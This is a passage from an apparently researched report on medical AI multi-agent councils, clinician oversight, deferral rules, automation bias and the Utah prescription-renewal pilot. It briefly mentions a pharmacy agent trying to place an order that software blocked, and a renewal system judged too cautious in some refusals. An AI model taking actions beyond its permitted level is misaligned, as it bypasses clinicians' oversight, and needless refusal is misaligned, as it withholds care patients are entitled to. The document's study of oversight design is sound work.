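Ye and colleagues sort medical language models into four levels, according to the actions open to them:

- **L0, inform:** the model explains medicine in general, such as what an MRI scan is, and gives no advice about a particular patient.
- **L1, transform and aggregate:** it extracts and organises information, for example by pulling the medication list out of a discharge note.
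- **L2, decision support:** it recommends something for a particular patient but takes no action.
- **L3, agents under supervision:** it plans, uses tools and prepares actions, such as drafting an order and queuing it for a clinician's signature.

The bleeding patient's council works at L2, because it recommends day seven and leaves the order to the physician. When the pharmacy agent tried to place a provisional order, the software blocked it, which kept the council at L2. If the council were allowed to queue draft orders, it would move up to L3. The physician would then not have to retype the advice as an order, which takes time and can introduce errors, but a drafted order is easier to sign without thinking.

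Unsolved problems at each level carry over to the levels above it. Extracting a medication list is an L1 task, and if the list omits the patient's ibuprofen, a correctly formatted L3 order for apixaban is still unsafe.

The scheme has no level for a system that acts without a clinician approving each action. Ye and colleagues expect later systems to carry out low-risk steps on their own, if the hospital has approved those steps in advance and restricts what the agents can access.

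### Five positions for the clinician

| Position | What brings the case to the clinician | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can change | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing each draft order | Every draft | The order, the reasons and the sources | Anything, before the order takes effect | A hurried clinician signs without checking |
| Settling disagreements | Agents give different answers | The competing answers and the evidence for each | The choice between them, or the whole plan | Agents agree on a mistake |
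| Receiving deferred cases | The estimated risk passes a threshold | The full case and the reason for the referral | The whole decision | The system is confident and wrong |
| Reviewing a sample afterwards | Random selection | Finished cases and any results so far | The rules for future patients | Harm has already happened, or the case is outside the sample |
| Supervising a system that acts within limits | An alarm, or an attempt to exceed the limits | A running list of actions | The action, if there is time to stop it, and the limits | A harmful action stays inside the limits |

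Only the first position guarantees that a clinician sees the recommendation to restart apixaban on day seven. The agents agreed, so they had no dispute to settle and no reason to report doubt. A reviewer who samples one case in ten would probably not see it. Supervision would help only if the hospital had put blood thinners outside the council's limits.

Even a signature doesn't guarantee that the physician finds the ibuprofen. She has to read the admission note or ask the patient.

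A hospital can combine these approaches, for example by requiring a clinician to sign every drug order, sending disagreements about anything else to the ward doctor, and having a committee review a sample of the remaining decisions. The agents' first votes are better for detecting disagreement than their final ones, because dissenting agents tend to switch to the majority view after discussion.

### A rule for deferral

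The system should refer a case to a clinician when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, H is the harm if nobody corrects it, and C is the cost of a review. H and C have to be in the same unit, which usually means putting a price on harm.

Suppose the hospital values the average harm from restarting apixaban on the wrong day at $50,000, because strokes and major bleeds sometimes follow. A clinician's time costs $150 an hour, so a six-minute review costs $15. If the council has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected harm is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, so the review is clearly worth it.

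The break-even point is p = C / H, or $15 / $50,000, which is 0.03%. The hospital could justify skipping the review only if the council were wrong fewer than three times in 10,000, and no published council comes close to that. The prices are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the harm cost only $5,000, the break-even point would still be only 0.3%.

By contrast, if an unnecessary blood count does $30 worth of harm in cost and discomfort, the break-even point is 50%, so the council should order the test by itself unless it is more likely than not to be unnecessary.

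The formula assumes that the clinician catches every error. If she catches only half of them, the review prevents half as much harm and the break-even point doubles. C should also include any harm from waiting, which is minimal for a drug that restarts next week but could be serious for a patient who is bleeding now.

### Twenty hours of review a day

If a council handles 200 cases a day and each takes six minutes to review, the reviews would take 1,200 minutes, or 20 clinician hours. That would fill the eight-hour shifts of two and a half clinicians. If a hospital sets aside two clinician hours instead, each case gets 36 seconds, slightly less than the physician in the invented audit record took.

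Deferring only some cases to clinicians shortens their review queue, by an amount that depends on how many cases the system handles alone. Ye and colleagues argue that a system that is 99% accurate on 20% of cases is preferable to one that is 80% accurate on 80% of them. With 200 cases a day, the first system would handle 40 and make about two errors in a five-day week, while the second would handle 160 and make 32 errors a day. But the first leaves clinicians 16 hours of review a day and the second only four, so a short-staffed hospital will feel pressure to choose the less accurate system.

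### When confidence is misleading

The deferral rule needs a trustworthy value for p. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence.

Suppose a mistake in the dose of the patient's stomach-protecting drug would do $500 worth of harm, and a clinician's review costs $15. Review is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 3%. The council reports a 1% chance of error on cases like this, so it doesn't refer them, but the true chance is 10%. The expected harm is $50 per case, more than three times the cost of a review, and nobody discovers the problem because no clinician reviews these cases. A hospital can guard against this by sending clinicians a random sample of the cases the council is confident about, as well as the doubtful ones.

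Getting a good confidence estimate from a language model is difficult. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, the probabilities a model assigns to its own words are only weakly related to whether its medical answer is right. Asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary works better, but it takes more computation and still misses some confident mistakes. MANANA, the epilepsy system, uses a similar method to measure its own confidence.

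Calibration is also an average over many patients. A council's past results might show that one in twenty of its recommendations is wrong because a medicine is missing from the chart, without showing which charts are incomplete.

### HetMedAgent: conflict and uncertainty scores

In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built HetMedAgent, a system for heart patients that includes a deferral score. One small specialist model reads the heart ultrasound report and another reads the electrocardiogram. A general language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, combines their findings with the patient's history. It predicts whether the patient will need hospital admission within 180 days, why, and how severe it will be.

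The system then averages three numbers:

- **Lack of confidence:** 1 minus the confidence of the most confident specialist.
- **Conflict:** how much the specialists' findings differ in meaning.
- **Incoherence:** how much each step of the written reasoning differs in meaning from the next.

If the average is above 0.5, the case goes to a clinician, who sees the preliminary decision with its reasoning and can change it. Below that, the system issues its answer without this review, but only as a recommendation. The clinician keeps final authority either way.

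Based on the score, the system referred 114 of 613 test cases (18.6%) to the clinician. At 200 cases a day, that would mean about 37 referrals and 3.7 hours of review. The system's F1 was about 1.5 times as high on the cases it kept as on those it referred, so the score picked out harder cases.

This average would not have picked out the bleeding patient. If the most confident agent on her council were 90% sure, the conflict score 0.1 and the incoherence score 0.2, the average would be only ((1 − 0.9) + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.13. Because the formula uses only the highest confidence, one very sure agent can also hide another's doubts. The conflict score measures difference in meaning rather than contradiction, so two agents who describe different but compatible findings can appear to disagree.

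Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measure reflects how predictable the specialist's words are, not whether the finding is correct. They also point out that the threshold ignores the severity of the case, and they suggest adjusting it accordingly. In terms of the deferral rule, HetMedAgent estimates something like p but leaves out H.

HetMedAgent can also adjust its threshold in response to the clinician's decisions. The threshold rises by 0.001 when the clinician accepts a referred decision unchanged and falls by 0.001 when the clinician changes it. In a simulation, this reduced referrals from 114 to 97 and separated easy from hard cases more sharply, but the simulated clinician always knew the right answer. A real clinician with automation bias would keep raising the threshold by accepting decisions too readily, so fewer cases would be referred for review. A hundred acceptances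 in a row would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6.

### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges agents in three tiers, modelled on how a hospital case passes from nurse to physician to specialist. One agent chooses the roles a case needs, and another assigns each role to a tier. Each agent that reads the case gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasons, and a yes-or-no vote on passing the case up. One yes vote is enough to propose passing it up, but agents in the next tier can refuse the case and send it back with comments. A final agent writes the assessment. The agents can also ask for a human clinician.

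The agents often requested human review even when they were confident. In most cases where an agent did so with confidence above 0.9, it had judged the risk to be high or critical. This is what the deferral rule recommends, because even a small chance of error justifies a review when the harm would be great.

The system beat single agents and other multi-agent designs on most of the five safety benchmarks it was tested on. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on a triage test, compared with 57.1% for the next best method, and responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke bad answers, compared with 60.6%. On two other tests, its lead was about one point, which is within the reported margins of error. The fifth result is hard to interpret because the paper defines a lower score as safer but treats the system's higher score as the best.

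Removing agents from the lowest tier hurt results the most. Putting the strongest models there and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest models throughout. A case that the lowest tier wrongly passes as safe never reaches a higher tier, so a hospital shouldn't save money by using its cheapest model there. The tiers also can't fix a poor choice of roles, since the system adds no new agents once a case is under way.

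In a separate evaluation, doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%. The doctors corrected some of its errors without making right answers wrong. This supports letting clinicians intervene, but four in ten answers were still wrong. The triage benchmark also tests which action fits a given ethical attitude when resources are scarce, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better treatment.

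### Guardrailed AMIE: review before the patient hears anything

Google's AMIE is a conversational system that interviews patients by text. In 2025, Google researchers tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, which takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. Its agents write up the interview and propose a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care physician reads the material on a screen built for this review, edits it and decides what to tell the patient. The physician doesn't have to be present for the interview, so she can review several cases in one sitting.

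The trial used 60 invented scenarios played by actors. It compared guardrailed AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, all under the same ban on giving advice. Blinded assessors rated the system's interviews, summaries and proposed plans above those of both groups, and decisions after the physician's review were also better. Reviewing took less time than physicians had spent on whole consultations in an earlier study.

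The comparison put the human groups at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge, because clinicians are normally free to advise the patients they interview. The trial is better evidence that this kind of review is workable than that AMIE outperforms clinicians at their usual job. The council never asked the bleeding patient anything. A system that takes a history could ask her what she buys for her knees, which would be its main advantage in her case.

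### Utah's plan to withdraw the physician in stages

In Utah, the health technology company Doctronic is testing a multi-agent system that renews existing prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reports that the pilot began in December 2025. State and federal law don't allow AI programs to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

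The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. It can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

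The agreement reduces the physician's part in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses the escalated cases every quarter.

Doctronic's proposal lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but gives no score the system must reach to enter the next phase. It also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the company's AI and clinicians had matching treatment plans 99.2% of the time, but urgent-care results are weak evidence about renewals.

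Apixaban and ibuprofen are both on the list of 192 drugs. Suppose the bleeding patient asked for an apixaban renewal soon after going home. The question about other medicines might reveal the ibuprofen that the hospital's council missed. But the system might learn about the bleed only if she mentioned it, because it relies on her answers, her bottle and the prescription network. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this kind of gap and examines whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

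### What has happened in Utah since

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot, which it had learned of only after the state made the agreement. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician checking every renewal, and that the system would have to show consistent safety before the pilot moved past that phase.

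The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

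Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

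The 97% agreement rate is inflated because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to its slides, reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another, so some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

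The system did not approve the renewal in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Fewer cases would then need a physician, but the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to the system in use.

If neither physician is satisfied with 3% of renewals, about 30 in every 1,000 are doubtful. If physicians moved to reviewing a 10% sample, it would include roughly three of those 30, and the other 27 patients would get their drugs before any physician looked. Most of the 27 might come to no harm, since a doubtful renewal often needs only another question.

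The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case, so the state should make clear which applies before that phase begins. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported further pilots in the wider programme with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the involvement of two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health. So far, the Doctronic results come from a system in which a physician reviews every renewal, so they can't show how safe the system is without that review.

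### Mandatory sign-off or conditional autonomy

Physicians' organisations want doctors to remain involved. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to Utah's medical board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The best argument for a mandatory signature is that a clinician can learn things the computer has no record of, by going to the bedside, noticing that the patient seems confused, or telephoning the patient's daughter. Requiring a signature also lets the clinician stop an error before it reaches the patient, and it identifies who is accountable for the decision.

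Requiring a doctor's signature doesn't give the doctor time to read the case. If the hospital provides two hours for 20 hours of work, the signature mostly shows that someone pressed a button. The requirement may even do harm if the agents' designers or the ward staff check less carefully because they expect a doctor to review the case later.

The case for conditional autonomy starts with the care patients miss while waiting for a doctor. Someone who runs out of apixaban and can't get an appointment has an untreated risk of stroke. Doctronic's proposal states that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so it is fairer to compare autonomous renewal with a quick renewal by a busy office than with a careful consultation. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps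 into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello considers the pilot's safeguards meaningful and thinks the shortages are a reason to take it seriously.

Autonomy also lets clinicians spend their time on the cases that need it, but only if the system can recognise those cases. None of the designs above has been shown to do this in routine care. Until one has, the case for autonomy is stronger for actions where a mistake does little harm, because a poor estimate of p in the deferral rule matters less there.

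Routine prescription renewals fall between a repeat blood count, which the council could order by itself, and the bleeding patient's apixaban, which needs a physician's signature. Renewing apixaban is much safer for someone who has taken it for years without trouble than for someone who bled last week, so a list of permitted drugs is not enough. The rules should also exclude patients with a recent bleed, and the system needs a reliable way to identify them.

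## How well clinicians catch a council's errors

A physician's signature protects a patient only if the physician notices the council's errors and can act on them. She needs time to read the case, enough knowledge to judge the advice, access to evidence that doesn't come from the council, and the authority to refuse. The bleeding patient's doctor knows that ibuprofen can cause ulcers, and she has the authority to reject any recommendation. But if she reads only the council's summary, which doesn't mention ibuprofen, she has no reason to think of it.

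*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, all of whom used language models. One pointed out that noticing a wrong answer takes some knowledge. Another thought doctors who work alone are more tempted to accept an answer because they have no colleague to discuss it with.

### The errors that get through

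If a council is wrong in a share e of cases and the clinician catches a share c of its errors, the share of cases in which an error reaches the patient is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose the council is wrong in 5% of cases and the clinician catches 60% of the errors. The clinician misses the other 40%, so 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of patients receive wrong advice. If the clinician comes to trust the council and catches only 20%, the figure rises to 4%. In a hospital with 200 cases a day, the number of patients who receive wrong advice would rise from four to eight a day.

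A more accurate council doesn't necessarily reduce the rate of uncaught errors. Suppose the vendor halves the council's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and clinicians, who now rarely see a mistake, go from catching 60% of errors to catching 20%. The rate of uncaught errors is then 0.025 × 0.8 = 2%, the same as before (0.05 × 0.4).

Clinicians can also replace good advice with bad. If they do this in a share f of the cases that the council gets right, the total rises by (1 − e) × f. If f is only 1%, the 2% in the first example becomes nearly 3%.

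Automation bias lowers the catch rate in two ways. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag. Accepting too high a dose of apixaban would be an error of commission. Missing the ibuprofen is an error of omission, and it is probably harder to avoid because the recommendation contains no false statement for the doctor to question.

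### Trials with right and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects of wrong AI suggestions on clinicians' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

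Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

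Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. The flawed-advice group's averages include three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

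Some of this deference has little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had. If a hospital replaced the council with a human consultant, its doctors could still follow bad advice.

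In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors their system made by itself rather than planted ones. The system, CORA, searches medical texts and cites the passages it uses. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

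In the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. They finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, a catch rate of about one-third. They finished with a wrong answer in the other 61, and in 67 of the decisions that CORA got right, so rejecting good advice accounted for slightly more of their final errors than accepting bad advice.

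Exam questions favour the machine in this comparison because the physician can't examine the patient or phone her family. They also test almost exclusively for errors of commission. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small study of draft discharge notes, looked at errors of both commission and omission. One of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed them, and the least experienced physician left them in.

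Six other drafts left something out. When the same six physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they omitted the same item 58% of the time. The researchers infer that the missing items mattered little, but this omission rate also suggests that a human reader is a weak check on what a document leaves out.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

The strongest evidence that AI assistance can reduce errors in practice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs the language model GPT-4o in the background while the clinician writes up the visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

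*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% reported that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

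Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a randomised trial of 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

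In both studies, the AI checked the clinician's decisions, whereas the bleeding patient's doctor has to check the AI's. That may explain much of why the results differed from those of the trials with planted errors. By the time AI Consult comments, the clinician has seen the patient and written down her own view. A hospital could use a council the same way, with the doctor choosing a date for restarting apixaban and the agents then checking it for problems.

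Even in this arrangement, clinicians weren't good at separating sound advice from unsound. Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of them.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the rate at which clinicians catch errors in routine care. It covers an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians opened with a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found harmful advice in 115. Clinicians disregarded it in 48 of those visits (42%) and followed it at least partly in the other 67, though the researchers found no patients who came to harm as a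 result. The researchers also found that clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

These figures probably overstate how attracted clinicians were to bad advice. In most cases rated as major safety concerns, the model had failed to flag a problem, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. The clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, while beneficial advice usually required a change. If a council were wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians caught 42% of those errors, 2.9% of patients would still receive wrong advice.

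### Correcting the agents while they talk

A clinician can also make suggestions earlier, while the agents are still discussing the case. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated this with GPT-4.1 agents. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more. The researchers found the turn at which the doctor agent's working diagnosis changed most and inserted a suggestion there, such as "consider dermatology and skin cysts". No humans took part, and another agent, which had the correct diagnosis, wrote both the right and the wrong suggestions.

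In the main test of 50 cases, accuracy was 50% without a suggestion, 56% with a right one, 60% with a right one that included reasons, and 48% with a wrong one, which is one fewer correct answer than without a suggestion. The headline figures, a rise of up to 40% with right suggestions and a fall of up to 6% with wrong ones, are not typical.

The gains of about 40 percentage points come from small sets of cases for which reported accuracy without help was only 19%. The 6% also understates the possible harm, because in another set of 25 cases, wrong suggestions during the conversation with the patient reduced accuracy from 60% to 32%.

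Correct suggestions also had a drawback, because the doctor agent then tended to settle on a diagnosis sooner and sometimes did not consult the specialist. After wrong suggestions, it ordered more tests and disagreed with the specialist more often, and an auditor could look for both patterns in the record.

The suggestions came from an agent that already had the answer, so the experiment measures how easily agents change course, not how often a real clinician would steer them correctly. It also suggests that clinicians could mistake their own opinions for independent advice. If the bleeding patient's doctor mentions that she usually restarts apixaban on day seven, the council may recommend day seven because she said so, and she may take that as a second opinion.

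In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found signs that real physicians' diagnoses influence an AI that sees them before giving its own. They compared a sample of the physicians' initial diagnoses with the AI's. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when the physicians entered their diagnoses first. A council should therefore produce its own opinion before it receives the doctor's.

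### Whether a unanimous council gets more trust

No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians trust a unanimous council more than a single model. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for second opinions from councils, does not study how these opinions affect clinicians, but it warns that a plausible one could push a physician toward a wrong decision.

The closest evidence comes from *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an experiment with people who weren't clinicians. Participants changed their opinions sooner and further when most of the agents agreed than when agreement spread gradually. A single dissenting agent tended to delay the change. Participants relied on agreement more for factual claims than for matters of preference. Doctors have more knowledge with which to resist, but a unanimous drug recommendation is the kind of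 factual claim on which agreement had the most influence.

Agreement among agents deserves more trust when they make their errors independently. If the three agents in the earlier vote calculation, each right 80% of the time, made independent errors, they would all be right with probability 0.512 and all be wrong with probability 0.008. A unanimous answer would then be right with probability 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time, and a doctor who assumes independence would expect about one unanimous answer in 65 to be wrong when one in five is.

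Real councils fall between these figures, and false consensus brings them closer to the worse one. The doctor can't tell where her own council falls from the words "all agents agree" unless she also knows whether the agents ran on the same model and read the same documents.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians may catch fewer errors after years of working with AI, because they get less practice deciding alone. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced it, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed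 without the software.

Critics point out that this was an observational comparison of different patients. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies after the software arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the drop. Three months is a short time for experienced endoscopists to lose a skill, so they may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to point something out, which would be easier to reverse. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is also a different task from judging a written recommendation.

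During Korom and colleagues' study at Penda, by contrast, the share of visits in which the clinician's first entry set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool. Some may only have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts, but better notes were part of the aim.

The two findings are compatible, since a tool that criticises a clinician's own decision gives her practice and feedback that she doesn't get when the tool decides first. Trainees are at greater risk than the Polish endoscopists, who had learned their skill before the software arrived. A young doctor who has always asked the council first may never acquire the knowledge she needs to catch its errors. A hospital could check for this by having clinicians decide some cases without the council and comparing the results over time.

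### What helps clinicians notice

Asking clinicians to record their own view before they see the AI's is the most popular remedy, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it reduced over-reliance. The result in medicine is less clear. Everett and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US physicians working through written cases. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

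This doesn't refute the remedy. The AI scored 87% by itself, and relying on advice that is usually right raises scores, so the trial couldn't show how well a recorded opinion protects against bad advice. The dermatology study is more discouraging, because all its physicians answered first and two-thirds of CORA's errors still ended in a wrong final answer. The best reason to record doctors' views may be that the hospital can then measure how often they change a right answer to a wrong one.

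Showing sources helps clinicians recognise good advice but can make bad advice more convincing. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians rating its sources found at least one that supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Among physicians who started with the right answer when CORA was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they thought no source supported CORA, but only 8 of 23 kept it if they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

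For the bleeding patient, a guideline passage could fully support restarting on day seven and still mislead her doctor, because it doesn't account for the ibuprofen. Links to the chart are therefore more useful than links to the literature, provided they come with a list of the documents that no agent opened.

The format of an explanation also affects how well clinicians catch errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats with 101 US radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses carried a higher risk that they would follow wrong advice. A reader can check each step against the scan and see a wrong one, even if the steps aren't how the model reached its answer.

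Evidence on showing clinicians dissent is mostly indirect. The display in the trial by Everett and colleagues showed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Physicians who used it did better than those without AI. An earlier study with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot had found no significant improvement. The researchers credit the new design, but nobody has tested the list of disagreements separately from the rest of the display.

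A warning tied to the individual case has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked on six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. The light also depends on the information the three models receive. If they had rated the bleeding council's recommendation from the same medication list, the light would probably have been green.

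Hospitals could also insert test cases with known errors into the review queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners watch. There seem to be no trials of this with clinicians who review AI advice, so it is unknown whether it keeps them alert. It would still give a rough estimate of the share of errors they catch. If clinicians catch 30 errors in 50 test cases, the true rate could be from about 46% to 74%. The software would have to withdraw each test case before an order could reach a real patient.

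Rejecting advice should be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If the bleeding patient's doctor can accept the council's recommendation of day seven with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the hospital is discouraging her from correcting the council's errors.

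Limiting the caseload is the most obvious remedy, but it is among the least studied. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, finds that the evidence on time pressure and automation bias is mixed and that the effect may depend on the task. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and those in the trial that varied the order took about 11. Reviewing 200 council cases a day at 12 minutes each would take 40 clinician hours. Clinicians on a ward that allows 36 seconds per case would probably catch fewer errors than these physicians did.

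## When a council is a regulated medical device

A hospital can decide how long a doctor has to review each case and how easily she can refuse the council's advice, but it has less freedom over whether to use the council. If the council counts as a medical device, its manufacturer usually needs a regulator's clearance or an outside assessment before selling it. Whether the council counts as a device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do.

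### Intended use in the United States

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify without any hardware. The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including programs for running a health facility and for storing patient records.

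The FDA could therefore regulate the same five agents when they advise on the bleeding patient's apixaban but not when they book her follow-up appointment. A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a council is regulated. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider their product's realistic outputs and whether it directs or takes action, as well as what they claim about it. A vendor would struggle to defend calling a council an "educational tool" if it was built to name the day a patient restarts a drug.

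Devices fall into three classes by risk. Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure instead. Class III devices need full approval with clinical evidence.

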